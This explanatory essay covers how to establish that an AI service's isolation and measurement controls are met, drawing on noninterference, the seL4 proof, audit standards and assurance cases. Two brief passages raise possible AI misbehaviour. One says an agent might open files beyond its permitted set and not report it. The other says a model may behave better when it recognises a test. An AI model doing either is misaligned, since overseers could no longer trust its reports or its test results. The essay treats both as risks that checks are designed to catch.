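The invented service's isolation control, "no session receives another customer's data", covers every possible session. One leak is enough to refute it, but a run of passing tests only puts an upper limit on the likely leak rate. The same is true of Doc2Harness's rule against reading files outside the workspace.

Arief and colleagues give an example of a requirement that sampling can't show to hold. It covers every slight alteration of an image, a continuous set that no finite number of samples can exhaust. A formal certificate can cover the whole set because it rests on calculated limits on the program's output that hold for every alteration.

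Testing can prove that an isolation requirement holds if the possible requests are few enough to try them all. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, did this for five public access policies. One of them allows 600,000 combinations of user, item and action, and a 2014 laptop built the full list in under half a second. They also show that a sample would not have been enough, because if a rule is wrong for 400 of the 600,000 requests, 1,000 random requests will miss the mistake about half the time.

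The operator of the invented service could do the same for the program that looks up customer records. Suppose a test copy has 50 customers, each with one item of each of the eight kinds of data. There are then 50 × 49 × 8 = 19,600 forbidden requests. A script can try all of them, though it could not try every sentence that a customer might type to the model.

### Rules that cover no requests

Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati studied a design in which a learned model decides who may access what, and a small trusted program called a shield can overrule it. The shield refuses any request that matches a list of "hard-deny" clauses, which someone writes from a prose description of the policy. The researchers asked three AI agents, running on Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, to write such clauses, then checked that each clause denied nothing the policy grants.

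Of the agents' 113 clauses, 12 covered no requests, so they passed this check trivially. One policy restricts "Registered Private Receivers", but all 16 private receivers in its data are unregistered. All three agents wrote a clause for that restriction, and none of those clauses blocks anyone. Such a clause isn't necessarily a mistake, because it might take effect if a receiver registers, but nobody should count it as a working protection. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati recommend reporting how many requests each clause covers, which the same check calculates without extra work.

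The opposite mistake was more common. Of the 109 clauses that the agents based on an explicit restriction, 63 denied something the policy grants. For example, one sentence allows only the sales department to view invoices, but a later rule lets auditors view them too. A suite of only forbidden requests would not reveal this mistake.

In the policy with 600,000 possible requests, once the faulty clauses were removed, those that had passed the check covered at most 3 per cent of the forbidden requests. The shield leaves the model's decision unchanged on the other forbidden requests. An operator could therefore prove that the shield works and that every clause is correct, and still depend on a learned model for nearly all of the isolation.

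The study also had to isolate the agents, because an agent that saw the policy's formal rules could have copied them. Each agent could read only five files, and the researchers checked that no formal notation remained in the policy text they supplied. Each agent also reported that it had read only those files. The access restriction is better evidence than these reports, since an agent that had opened another file might not have reported it.

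### Influence without disclosure

A service can also leak information about a customer without revealing any of that customer's records. Suppose the invented service starts telling customers what similar businesses pay for delivery. In a test copy with three customers, A pays £8, B pays £10 and C pays £18. Customer A asks for the typical price, and the service replies "£12", the average. The reply contains neither B's name nor B's price, so an oracle that searches for them records a pass.

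The tester then changes B's price to £22 and asks again as A. The reply is now "£16". Only B's data changed, so B's data must have affected what A saw. If A knows that three customers contribute to the average, A can work out that the other two now pay £12 more in total.

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave this kind of isolation a precise definition, which they called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. Let w be any sequence of commands from all users. Then B does not interfere with A if, for every w,

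what A sees after w = what A sees after w with B's commands removed

The delivery feature fails this test. If B had never entered a price, A would have seen £13, the average of £8 and £18, instead of £12.

Their example is a file that does not exist at the start. If the commands for creating, changing and deleting it do not interfere with a certain user, the system must always report to that user that the file doesn't exist, whatever others have done to it. This is stricter than refusing to open the file, since even "access denied" would reveal that it exists.

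Goguen and Meseguer's definition does not deal with checking who a user is, or with secrets that someone works out from information they are allowed to have.

### Why a single run may not show a violation

Clarkson and Schneider explain in *Hyperproperties* (2009) why ordinary tests miss the delivery leak. Some security rules, such as access rules, apply to each run of a system separately. If a log shows that A opened B's invoice, that log alone proves a violation.

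Noninterference is different, because whether one run is acceptable depends on what happens in other runs. The reply "£12" to A is a leak if it depends on what B paid, and checking that requires knowing what A would have received if B had paid a different price. Noninterference is a rule about the whole set of a system's possible runs, which Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty.

For some hyperproperties, two runs are enough to prove a violation. One such hyperproperty requires that two runs that start out looking the same to a user continue to look the same. Programmers can check this by combining a program with a copy of itself, giving both the same public inputs but different secrets, and seeing whether their public outputs match.

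Other violations take more than two runs to prove. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into k shares, any one of which is harmless, and must never output all of them. Proving a violation can take k runs. An AI service could leak a customer's address in a similar way if each of several sessions revealed one piece of it.

Randomness makes testing harder because a tester has to compare how often each output occurs as well as which outputs occur. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a system that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies a rule that only concerns which outputs are possible. But if the three choices are equally likely, the output matches the secret two-thirds of the time.

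Some versions of noninterference for unpredictable systems can't be refuted by any finite number of runs. They require that anything A sees with one set of B's data also be possible with any other set. If a reply seen with one set doesn't appear in a thousand runs with another, it may still appear in the next run.

### A paired test

To look for influence in the invented service, a tester could do the following:

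1. Make two copies of the test environment that differ only in B's data.
2. Run the same session as A in both, with the same model version, clock and random seed.
3. Compare everything A could observe, including replies, error messages, the number of search results and response times.
4. Repeat the comparison with two identical copies, to see how much the results vary anyway.
5. As a positive control, repeat it with A's own data changed in a way that ought to change the reply.

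If the replies vary at random, the tester needs many pairs. Suppose the service offers A a discount in 50 per cent of sessions with one version of B's data and 60 per cent with the other. The tester needs about 390 sessions with each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 per cent significance level. Comparing the text that the service sends to the model often takes less work. The program that assembles this text is usually predictable, so a single difference can show that B's data entered A's session.

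A difference in the paired test is not always a breach. For example, if the operator allows averages over at least 100 customers, the test will flag a flow of information that the policy permits. The operator has to write down the permitted flows before anyone can classify the result.

Passing a paired test also leaves a gap, because it compares only two versions of B's data in one conversation. Other kinds of evidence cover more cases but rely on different assumptions:

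| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of forbidden access | The service refused these requests | Requests nobody tried, and influence without disclosure |
| Paired runs | These changes to B's data did not affect what A saw | Other changes and other conversations |
| Configuration inspection | The settings match the intended permissions | Whether the software obeys its settings |
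| Information-flow analysis | The code under analysis has no path from B's data to A | Paths outside that code |
| Machine-checked proof | No run of the modelled system breaks the stated rule | Whether the model fits the real system, and whether the rule is the right one |

Configuration inspection can be automated on a large scale. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati cite Zelkova, a tool that translates access policies for Amazon's cloud service into logical formulas to determine what they permit. Information-flow analysis tends to produce false alarms. Goguen and Meseguer complained that it collects every path along which information might flow, so analysts have to examine many that could never occur.

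### What the seL4 proof assumes

The best-known machine-checked proof of isolation is for seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls programs' access to memory and the processor. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved a version of noninterference for its 8,830 lines of C code in *seL4* (2013). They divided programs into partitions and proved that information flows between partitions only as a stated policy permits. They assumed that every program running after start-up is malicious and that all of these programs cooperate to break the policy.

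The isolation work took about 51 person-months. It relied on an earlier proof that the code meets its specification, which had taken about 25 person-years.

The attempt to prove isolation also uncovered leaks. For example, seL4 deletes an object when the last permission to use it disappears. A partition that gave up its own permission could therefore learn whether another partition still held one. Some of the leaks surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years, so they probably wouldn't have thought to test for them.

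Murray and colleagues closed this path by assuming that whoever sets up the system keeps a spare copy of each such permission where no partition can reach it. They also assumed that the hardware, compiler, start-up code and a small amount of assembly code were correct, that devices could not access memory directly, and that all interrupts except the timer's were off. An operator who breaks one of these conditions can no longer rely on the proof. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, however, the compiler no longer needs to be trusted on processors where a tool can verify its output.

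Murray and colleagues list three reasons published security proofs have failed: the proof was invalid, its assumptions were unrealistic, or the property was too weak or did not mean what people thought. A computer checked the seL4 proof, so it is very unlikely to be invalid. People still have to judge whether it has either of the other two problems.

The main gap in the proof was timing. Programs that take turns on a processor share its cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. What one program does can change how quickly the next gets its data, so timing can carry information between partitions even when neither can read the other's memory. As Murray and colleagues said, the proof's model of the machine did not include time at this level of detail.

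Cock, Ge and colleagues (2014), in *The Last Mile*, measured how much information leaked between partitions on real processors running the verified kernel. On one Arm processor, a program could send 2,400 bits per second to another partition through the cache. After they divided part of the cache between partitions and cleared the rest at each switch, the rate fell to about 25 bits per second. In theory, that could still leak a 1,024-bit encryption key in a little over 40 seconds. They concluded that any assurance case needs measurements on the hardware where the system will run.

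Twelve years later, the gap is still open. The *Time Protection* project page of Trustworthy Systems, the group behind this work, describes complete protection as impossible on present hardware. Sison's *Where are we with Time Protection?* (2026) explains that the x86 and Arm processors the group evaluated had no instruction for clearing some of their internal state. The group is now working with new hardware and extending the proof to cover timing. Sison reported in September that the proof for the kernel's abstract model was still in progress. The group had changed its approach because the original plan caused more than 685 breakages in the existing proofs.

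The 2013 proof is still useful despite these limits. It rules out a large class of leaks that no number of tests could rule out, and it gives reviewers a list of assumptions to examine. But verifying the kernel does not verify the whole system, as Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*. If the invented service ran on seL4 and handled all its customers in a single partition, the proof would not cover leaks between those customers.

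### When passes support isolation

Few operators can afford such a proof for a whole AI service. Test passes can still give good support for isolation if three premises hold:

1. The design confines each customer's data to a known list of paths, and each path has a check that does not depend on the model's choices.
2. Tests have exercised the check on every path, and would have failed without it.
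3. Monitoring would reveal a leak by any path missing from the list.

Premise 1 matters most because it replaces a claim about everything customers might type with a claim about a few ordinary programs. A credential that opens only A's records satisfies this premise, but an instruction to the model doesn't.

The invented service currently fails premise 1. Ten lines of its look-up program let support staff open any customer's records, and the delivery feature combines everyone's prices. The operator could move support access to a separate system and either remove the delivery feature or write a rule that permits it. More passing tests could not establish this premise, because tests exercise only the paths that somebody has thought of. Establishing it requires a review of the design and code, though the seL4 experience suggests that even experts will miss some paths.

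The service also fails premise 2, because its 40 isolation cases cover only five of the eight kinds of data. For each kind, the operator could use a script to request B's data from A's session, confirm that B can get the same data, repeat the forbidden request with the check removed, and run one paired test. These 32 tests, four for each kind, would be much better evidence than the current 40.

One customer's result applies to the others only if the code treats all customers alike. It might not, for example, if two companies have merged their accounts. Trying all 19,600 forbidden requests would remove much of this doubt, provided the test copy includes such unusual accounts.

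For premise 3, the service could log the owner of every record it opens and raise an alert when the owner is not the session's customer. Planting a leak in a test copy would show whether the alert works. This monitor would miss leaks through timing, and if it gets the customer's identity from the same faulty field as the access check, it will make the same mistake. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati mention another approach, OPMonitor, which looks for excessive permissions by comparing them with a baseline inferred from logs. A leak that was already happening when the system recorded those logs would presumably look normal.

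Monitoring can't make the control hold as written either, because an alert comes after another customer has received the data. It supports a different claim, that the operator will notice a leak and stop it. The operator should therefore limit the isolation claim to the paths in premise 1. After the repairs, it could reasonably claim that no session of this build can open another customer's stored records through the eight listed paths, provided the login system identifies customers correctly. The login system needs its own tests, because even a perfect filter will return B's records to someone else who has logged in as B.

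## What would show that a measurement requirement is met?

Isolation is a property of the invented service, while the measurement control describes what the operator does: "the operator measures the rate of harmful answers before every release, by a documented method, and acts on the result". In each of the 50 cases tagged to this control, a tester sends the model a harmful request, such as a request for help stalking someone, and the case passes if the model refuses.

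The 50 passes would look the same if the operator had skipped the measurement before every earlier release, since the model may refuse only because the company that trained it did a good job. The likelihood ratio of each pass is therefore close to 1, though probably slightly above it, because operators that measure tend to fix what they find. Failures would also be weak evidence that the control is not met. An operator that finds 4 per cent of answers harmful and delays the release has met the control, even though some cases failed.

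The test run's log, rather than its passes, provides some evidence about the control. A dated entry shows that somebody sent 50 harmful requests to a particular build on a particular day. If that day was before the release, the run counts as one observation of the operator taking a measurement, whether the suite has 50 cases or 500.

### What NIST's Measure function asks for

Most of the Measure function in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) also concerns what an organisation does. Under Measure 1.1, it chooses metrics for the most significant risks first, and documents any risks that "will not – or cannot – be measured". Measure 1.2 has it regularly assess whether its metrics are appropriate and its existing controls effective. Measure 1.3 calls for assessors who are independent or at least were not front-line developers of the system. Measure 2.1 covers documentation of "test sets, metrics, and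 details about the tools used". Measure 3.3 is the feedback process through which users report problems. (Promptfoo gives that description to item 4.1, but NIST's 4.1 is about connecting measurement approaches to the setting where people use the system.)

A model's replies cannot show that an organisation does any of these things. Test results are more relevant to Measure 2.5, which requires the system to be "demonstrated to be valid and reliable", and to Measure 2.6, which covers safety. But Measure 2.6 also calls for regular evaluation, so showing that it is met requires evidence about both the system and the organisation.

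Acting on measurement results falls mainly under a separate function, Manage. Manage 1.1 calls for a decision on whether development or deployment should proceed, and Manage 2.4 calls for assigning responsibility for switching off systems that behave in unintended ways. The invented control combines parts of Measure and Manage, so even perfect measurement records would support only part of it.

### Examine, interview, test

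NIST has a separate guide to assessing security and privacy controls, SP 800-53A, whose current revision NIST (2022) published in January 2022. NIST describes its purpose as verifying that controls are implemented, meet their stated objectives and achieve the desired outcomes. Ross and Pillitteri (2024), in *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*, derive a set of procedures from it and define its three methods:

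- Examine: review or analyse documents, mechanisms or activities.
- Interview: discuss them with the people involved.
- Test: exercise a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and compare what happens with what should happen.

An assessor can test an activity as well as a machine, for example by having staff carry out an incident response plan.

Each procedure splits a requirement into determination statements, which an assessor can decide one at a time. If the requirement leaves a value for the organisation to choose, such as how long an account may stay inactive, the first statement asks whether the organisation has chosen one. The measurement control could be split like this:

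| Determine whether | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The operator has defined what rate requires action | Examine the policy |
| It has a documented method | Examine the questions, scorer and grading instructions |
| It measures before every release | Compare the list of releases with dated reports |
| It uses the documented method | Rescore the stored replies from one release and compare the rate |
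| It acts on the result | Examine past decisions, interview whoever made them, and submit a deliberately bad build to see whether anybody stops it |

None of the 50 cases fits any row of this table. NIST uses the same split in its series on automated assessment, where testable checks connect the determination statements to the controls. The mismatch would have been much easier to see if the invented operator had tagged its cases to determination statements instead of whole controls.

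The three methods have two attributes, depth and coverage, which set how rigorous and how broad the assessment is. *800-53a*, a set of notes on the guide, gives three levels for each: basic, focused and comprehensive. An assessor who rescores every reply behind one report has gone deep with little coverage, while one who glances at the reports for all releases has done the reverse. (Coverage here refers to what the assessor looked at, not what the test cases touched.)

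Every determination statement ends in one of two findings. "Satisfied" means that the assessment objective has been met. "Other than satisfied" means that there may be a problem, or that the assessor could not get enough information to decide. These two findings are less informative than the three verdicts in Jeon's repaired gate, because a missing report and a bad one get the same label, but they also prevent missing evidence from counting as a pass.

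A finding also doesn't guarantee that anyone responds to it. NASA's inspector general reviewed one system in which NASA itself had rated controls "other than satisfied". For 11 of those controls, NASA had prepared neither a plan of action nor a documented risk-based decision, although federal and NASA policies required one or the other. An assessor who examined only the measurements would have missed this.

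### What auditors count as good evidence

Financial auditors also judge whether organisations follow their policies, as will the outside auditors that AI companies have promised the White House. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditing companies listed in the United States. Its *AS 1105* distinguishes between whether evidence is sufficient, which depends on quantity, and whether it is appropriate, which depends on quality. Appropriate evidence must be both relevant to the conclusion and reliable. More evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality, so another 500 refusals would not help the invented operator.

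The relevance of the evidence depends partly on where the auditor starts. To find releases without a measurement report, the auditor has to start from the list of releases and look for a report on each one. Starting from the operator's reports and matching each to a release can reveal a report for a release that never happened, but not a release without a report. The PCAOB also has auditors check that information from the company is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over it. Here, that could mean comparing the list of releases with the hosting provider's records.

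Evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable independent source or if the auditor obtains it directly. Watching staff carry out a measurement shows only how they do it at that moment, and they may work differently because somebody is watching, much as a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing a company's controls over its financial reporting, ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least evidence to most, they are asking staff, observing them, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Asking staff is never enough on its own to conclude that a control is effective.

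The clearest objection to the 50 tags comes from the same standard, which says auditors must test a control directly and can't infer that it works from finding no errors in the accounts. The accounts may be correct because a careful clerk made no mistakes, even if the manager never reviewed them as required. Similarly, the invented model may be harmless even if nobody measures it. Auditors do consider clean accounts when they assess the risk and decide how much to test the control, and refusals could reasonably be used the same way.

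### A good design and a year of practice

Under AS 2201, a control is designed effectively if it would meet its objective when people with the necessary authority and competence operate it as prescribed. It operates effectively if it works as designed and the people performing it have that authority and competence. GAO's *FISCAM Security Management Questionnaire* (2026), part of the US federal manual for auditing information systems, adds a step between the two, checking whether the control exists and has been put into operation. To assess operation, GAO's auditors also consider whether the control was applied at the relevant times, how consistently, and by whom or what.

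The invented control has at least two design problems that would remain even if the operator followed it perfectly. It doesn't say what rate requires action, so an operator could release a model with any rate after a short meeting and claim to have acted. It also doesn't say what counts as a release. If only a new model counts, the operator can rewrite the model's instructions every week without measuring anything.

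People may not follow even a good design, and auditors can only learn whether they do from the record over time. The PCAOB notes that testing over a longer period provides more evidence, as does testing closer to the date the conclusion covers. Even an opinion about a single date needs evidence that the controls worked for a sufficient period beforehand. An auditor could therefore learn little about the rest of the year from one well-documented measurement taken last week.

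### How many occasions to check

Auditors usually check a sample because, as the UK regulator FRC points out, it is often impractical to examine every time a control operated. Wolters Kluwer, which sells audit software, gives the traditional sample sizes as two for a monthly control, eight for a weekly one and 30 for one that operates daily or more often. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2001) bases sample size on how effective the auditor expects the control to be and how many deviations are likely.

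Linford & Co, an audit firm, gives the example of a company whose 389 employees must all attend security training. The auditor checks 25 of them. One absence widens the sample to 40, a second widens it to 60, and after a third the auditor concludes that the control isn't operating effectively.

If 25 checks find no deviation, the formula for a run of passes gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 11 per cent on the failure rate. One deviation in 40 checks or two in 60 gives roughly the same bound, which is presumably why the sample grows that way. The extra chances to pass weaken the result a little, because a control that fails 11.3 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of passing on the first 25 checks but about an 8 per cent chance of passing at some stage.

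Financial auditors can accept a bound of 11 per cent because they don't rely on tests of controls alone; they also have to check the accounts. Under AS 2201, a control can be effective despite some deviations. Wolters Kluwer reports that the assumption that a clean sample shows the control worked every time often turns out to be false, even in large organisations that appear to have strong controls.

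Small samples are less reliable when a control operates rarely. Suppose the invented operator made 12 releases last year and measured before nine of them. A random sample of two releases would miss the three unmeasured ones 55 per cent of the time, and a sample of three would miss them 38 per cent of the time. With only 12 releases, the auditor should check them all, which AS 1105 suggests when an auditor can automate a procedure and apply it to every item. Hand-picking the riskiest releases is also acceptable, but the results can't be extended to the other releases.

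### When is one test enough?

Auditors often argue that one test of an automated control is enough because a program, unlike a clerk, does the same thing every time. The PCAOB allows a related practice called benchmarking. Once auditors have tested a fully automated control, they may rely on that baseline in later years without repeating the test, provided they verify that the control has not changed and keep testing the company's controls over program changes, access and computer operations.

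The argument has three premises. The program must be deterministic, so that the same input always produces the same result. The program and everything it depends on, including data such as a table of interest rates, must be unchanged. And the organisation must manage changes well enough that nobody could have altered the program unnoticed.

A release gate that blocks any build without a measurement report could satisfy all three. It would need two tests, one without a report and, as a positive control, one with. After that, an auditor could reasonably rely on it until somebody changed it. But the gate shows only that a report exists. If a language model grades the answers behind that report, the argument is much weaker:

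- Determinism often fails, as it did for the judge model in Larsen's experiment.
- The "no change" premise fails whenever the supplier updates the model, or the operator edits the grading instructions.
- Change management may fail because the operator's records cover only its own changes. PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software that the customer can't modify. A customer can't modify a hosted model either, but the supplier can, perhaps without telling anyone.

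An operator can partly solve this by running its own copy of the model, or by using a fixed version that the supplier promises not to change. Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the randomness. Even then, one test would show only that the model gives the same answer to the same question. One correct interest calculation is good evidence about the next because both use a formula that an auditor can read. A language model has no such formula, and a slight rewording may change its answer. This is the most serious problem because fixing the version doesn't help.

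### How evidence goes out of date

A report that the operator measured release 7 before launch stays true, but the rate in it describes that release's model, instructions and tools, and may be wrong for release 8. Evidence about the operator's habits stays useful for longer, though it also weakens if the person who always ran the measurement leaves.

Keeping complete logs doesn't solve the problem. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) cites work on the "Replay Divergence Problem", in which the same log can lead to different outputs once the model version or prompt has changed. An auditor who feeds last year's questions to this year's model measures only the current model, so checking last year's rate requires last year's replies or a working copy of the old system.

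For the invented service, these events should trigger new work:

| Event | What it puts in doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, instructions or settings | The measured rate | Measure again before release |
| New tool or source of data | The rate, and whether the questions still suit the service | Add questions about the tool, then measure again |
| New judge model or grading instructions | Comparisons with earlier rates | Score the last release's stored replies with both scorers |
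| New release process or staff | Evidence that the operator always measures | Check the next few releases in full |
| A harmful answer in live use that the tests missed | The method | Find out why the method missed it, revise it and measure again |

The operator also needs a maximum age for results, since a supplier's update or a change in how customers use the service may not trigger a retest. When auditors test a control partway through the year, the PCAOB has them decide what further evidence they need for the remaining months, based on the control's risks, the strength of the earlier evidence, the time left and the chance of significant changes. Asking staff may be enough if the risk is low, but it probably isn't for a service whose model changes every few weeks.

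### Records that look sufficient

The remaining danger is a record that exists but can't answer the question put to it. Solozobov built DEMM-Bench to measure how often simple checks make this mistake. Each of its 64 synthetic cases contains records of one decision by an AI agent. The cases combine eight kinds of record with eight conditions. In one condition the records are complete, and in each of the other seven a script damages them in a set way, for example by removing:

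- the chain of approval behind the action,
- the policy that applied,
- the context, including the model version, prompt version and list of tools,
- or everything except the final action.

Another condition makes the records conflict about who acted. A case counts as sufficient only if its records establish every property that the question needs, such as who acted, on whose authority and under which policy. Only the eight complete cases qualify. A checking rule overclaims when it accepts a case that is not sufficient, and the overclaim rate is the number of such mistakes divided by all 64 cases:

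| Rule: accept the case if it has | Cases accepted | Overclaims | Overclaim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trace of the agent's steps | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| A record in a valid format | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| A ledger entry, such as a signed log record | 40 | 32 | 50% |
| All four documents on a checklist | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| A record that passes the validator for its kind | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Every needed property, according to Solozobov's scorer | 8 | 0 | 0% |

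A rule that rejected everything would also have an overclaim rate of zero, so Solozobov checks how often each rule rejects a sufficient case. None of the six rules rejected any. The last three rules therefore classified all 64 cases correctly, so a plain checklist did as well as the property-by-property scorer at deciding which cases to accept. The scorer can also report what is missing, but it was right on only 56.25 per cent of the individual properties.

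Solozobov makes clear that the 75 per cent figure does not estimate how often real auditors or dashboards overclaim. The same set of rules both damages the records and determines the correct answers. Within each condition, every simple rule overclaimed on either all eight cases or none, so the 64 cases are closer to eight observations, as with the variants of the isolation templates. The benchmark does show exactly which gaps each rule fails to detect. When the script removed the model version, prompt version and tool list, the first two rules still accepted every case.

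Suppose the auditor reads the invented operator's nine reports and finds that four don't name the model version, so nobody can tell whether those four measured the build that customers received. The "50 of 50" in the dashboard row should then become "measured before 5 of 12 releases, 4 undetermined, 3 not measured". The auditor still has to find out whether anyone acted on the results for those five releases.

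## How do assurance cases decide that the evidence is enough?

The operator of the invented service could by now have test results, a review of the look-up code, a monitor and some release records. Someone still has to decide whether this evidence is enough to claim that the service keeps customers' data apart. In some industries, engineers have to set out such decisions in an assurance case. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that standards require one for railway systems and cars, and that regulators increasingly want one for medical devices.

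### Making the link open to challenge

An assurance case connects its evidence to its claims with arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument as the rule that leads from the evidence, or from smaller claims, to the claim above. A finished case looks like a tree, with one claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

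People can easily draw a line from evidence to a claim without arguing that the evidence supports it, which leaves a reviewer no reasoning to dispute. Several notations therefore treat the line itself as something people can argue about. In the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, a standard format for such cases, the term for this line is "asserted evidence", which reminds readers that somebody is asserting the connection. In Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing cases, an author can mark a line as an "assurance claim point" and attach a separate argument for trusting it.

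In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, each argument step has its own box containing a written justification. Most steps also need side-claims, which are extra conditions that must hold for the step to work. For test results, the side-claim usually covers provenance, for instance that the testers used the real build and a trustworthy oracle. A reviewer who disagrees with a step attaches a defeater, a specific reason for doubt, to the part that seems wrong.

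Bloomfield and Rushby want each step of the argument to be deductive wherever possible, meaning that the claim must be true if everything beneath it is true. "We found no leaks on eight paths, so there are no leaks" is not deductive. Adding the side-claim "there are no other paths" makes it deductive and turns an unstated doubt into something definite that reviewers can check.

### A small case for isolation

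Suppose the operator has run the 32 tests suggested earlier, four for each of the eight kinds of data, and all gave the hoped-for results. The top of its case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | No session of this build can open another customer's stored records |
| Argument | The service reads records through eight paths, and a check on each path refuses requests for other customers' records |
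| Side-claim | There are no other paths |
| Side-claim | The login system identifies customers correctly |
| Subclaims | One for each path, such as "the invoice check refuses every request for another customer's invoice" |
| Evidence | The four test results for each path, with their provenance |

Each subclaim needs an argument too. For invoices, the measured result is that a script requested B's invoice from A's session and got nothing. To conclude that the check refuses every such request, the operator must also claim that the code treats all customers alike, which a reviewer can confirm by reading the code.

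A reviewer now raises two defeaters. One is that the empty-store problem may have returned, in which case the forbidden requests failed only because B's records were missing. The operator can answer this from the existing results, because B opened the same records in the same run, and the script opened them from A's session after an engineer removed the check. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend keeping an answered doubt like this in the case, because later reviewers will probably have the same one.

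The other defeater is support mode, the ten lines of code that let staff open any customer's records. It is a ninth path, so the side-claim "there are no other paths" is false. The top claim is now unsupported, but it could still be true, because customers might have no way to reach support mode. The operator has to close this path and then review the code again, since more passing tests on the other eight paths would provide no evidence about this one.

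The philosopher John Pollock called a defeater "rebutting" if it challenges a claim, as the support mode does, and "undercutting" if it challenges the reasoning. Later writers added "undermining" for a defeater that challenges the evidence, like the doubt about the empty store.

### Soundness and residual doubts

Assurance 2.0 requires a case to be sound. Its parts must fit together, and human evaluators must accept the justification for each step and judge that the evidence for each useful claim carries enough weight. They can judge weight with a likelihood ratio or a similar measure, or by informal reasoning along the same lines. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest experimenting with numbers to find a suitable threshold, but advise against making it a rigid rule. In practice, the evaluators of each case choose a threshold they are prepared to defend.

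A defeater may stay open only if the evaluators accept it as a residual doubt, one that nobody can remove and that poses a tolerable risk. Bloomfield and Rushby sort doubts by risk, meaning likelihood multiplied by the severity of the consequences. Significant doubts need fixing. Minor doubts can stay if there are few enough (they suggest that ten might be acceptable where 100 would not), and negligible ones can stay even in large numbers.

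For example, a program might scan the invented service's code and raise an alarm at each query that seems to lack a customer filter. An engineer then dismisses some alarms as false. Each dismissal may leave only a minor doubt, but after 100 dismissals there is a fair chance that at least one of the alarms was real.

If the evaluators have found all the residual doubts, they can put a limit on the combined risk of error:

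P(claim is false) ≤ P(gap in the reasoning) + P(fault in the evidence) + P(faulty justification)

An operator who has three doubts about a claim, and judges them 2, 1 and 1 per cent likely to be true, could say that the claim has at most a 4 per cent chance of being false, provided the list of doubts is complete. That condition is hard to meet, because the doubts that cause trouble are often those that nobody listed.

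The evaluators finish by writing what Bloomfield and Rushby call a sentencing statement, which at least makes someone answerable for how much evidence counts as enough. In it, the evaluators give their verdict and declare that they understand the system, have actively explored doubts and have identified what evidence could disprove the case.

### Counting the doubts that remain

Francis Bacon proposed in 1620 that people could establish a scientific theory by refuting every reason it might be false. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein) applies this idea to assurance cases. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt", which grows as people eliminate the reasons a claim might be false.

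The operator could report progress by counting the doubts it has eliminated, such as seven of nine about isolation. The claim is acceptable only when all nine are gone, so nobody has to choose a numerical threshold.

Whoever lists the doubts also sets the total, so an operator that never thought of support mode would have a shorter list and finish it sooner. If a reviewer then added support mode, the score would fall from eight of eight to eight of nine, even though the operator would know more about its system. A count also gives every doubt the same weight, whether it concerns a mislabelled log file or a missing access check. The count is useful to engineers working through a list, but an outsider needs to read the list itself.

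### Putting a probability on the top claim

Other methods assign probabilities to the evidence and side-claims, then combine them into a probability for the top claim. Suppose the operator is 99 per cent confident in each of the eight subclaims about isolation and 95 per cent confident in each of the two side-claims. Bloomfield and Rushby offer two ways to combine these figures:

- Multiply them, which assumes that they are independent: 0.99⁸ × 0.95² = 0.83.
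- Add up the doubts and subtract the total from 1: 1 − (8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.05) = 0.82.

Adding the doubts is more cautious because the result is a lower limit however the doubts are related. Both methods show where more work would help. Perfect tests on all eight paths would raise the product only to 0.90, because the remaining doubt is about missing paths and the login system. Another code review would therefore help the operator more than another thousand tests.

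A confidence figure can also affect how many tests are necessary. Let c be the probability that the service has no fault that could cause a leak, and q the probability that a session leaks if there is such a fault. Then

P(a session leaks) = (1 − c) × q

Suppose the target is 1 in 1,000. If the assurance case provides no confidence, c is 0 and the tests have to show that q is at most 1 in 1,000, which takes 2,995 passes at 95 per cent confidence. If c is 0.9, they only have to show that q is at most 1 in 100, which takes 299 passes. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that this version takes a shortcut by mixing uncertainty about the system with uncertainty about what will happen in use. The result is also an average, so an operator who reasoned this way about ten services should expect one of them to have a fault, and that service could leak in up to 1 session in 100.

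Someone also has to decide how much assurance is enough. In aviation, standards and regulations require more rigour when a failure would be more serious. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* found no comparable standard for the most advanced AI models in February 2025, so developers had to decide for themselves. A developer can also make a weaker claim that is easier to support, such as "fewer than 1 session in 1,000 leaks" instead of "no session leaks".

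### Why the figures are hard to trust

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, which represent how uncertain facts depend on each other. Another five used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which distinguish evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. Graydon and Holloway varied the details of the proposers' own published examples and found that every method could produce an implausible result.

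Graydon and Holloway also criticised the evidence for the methods. They knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results when working safety engineers used them. Proponents usually present one worked example with a plausible answer, and seldom run a controlled experiment or check the method against historical cases. One plausible example is much like an easy test, because a bad method could often pass it too.

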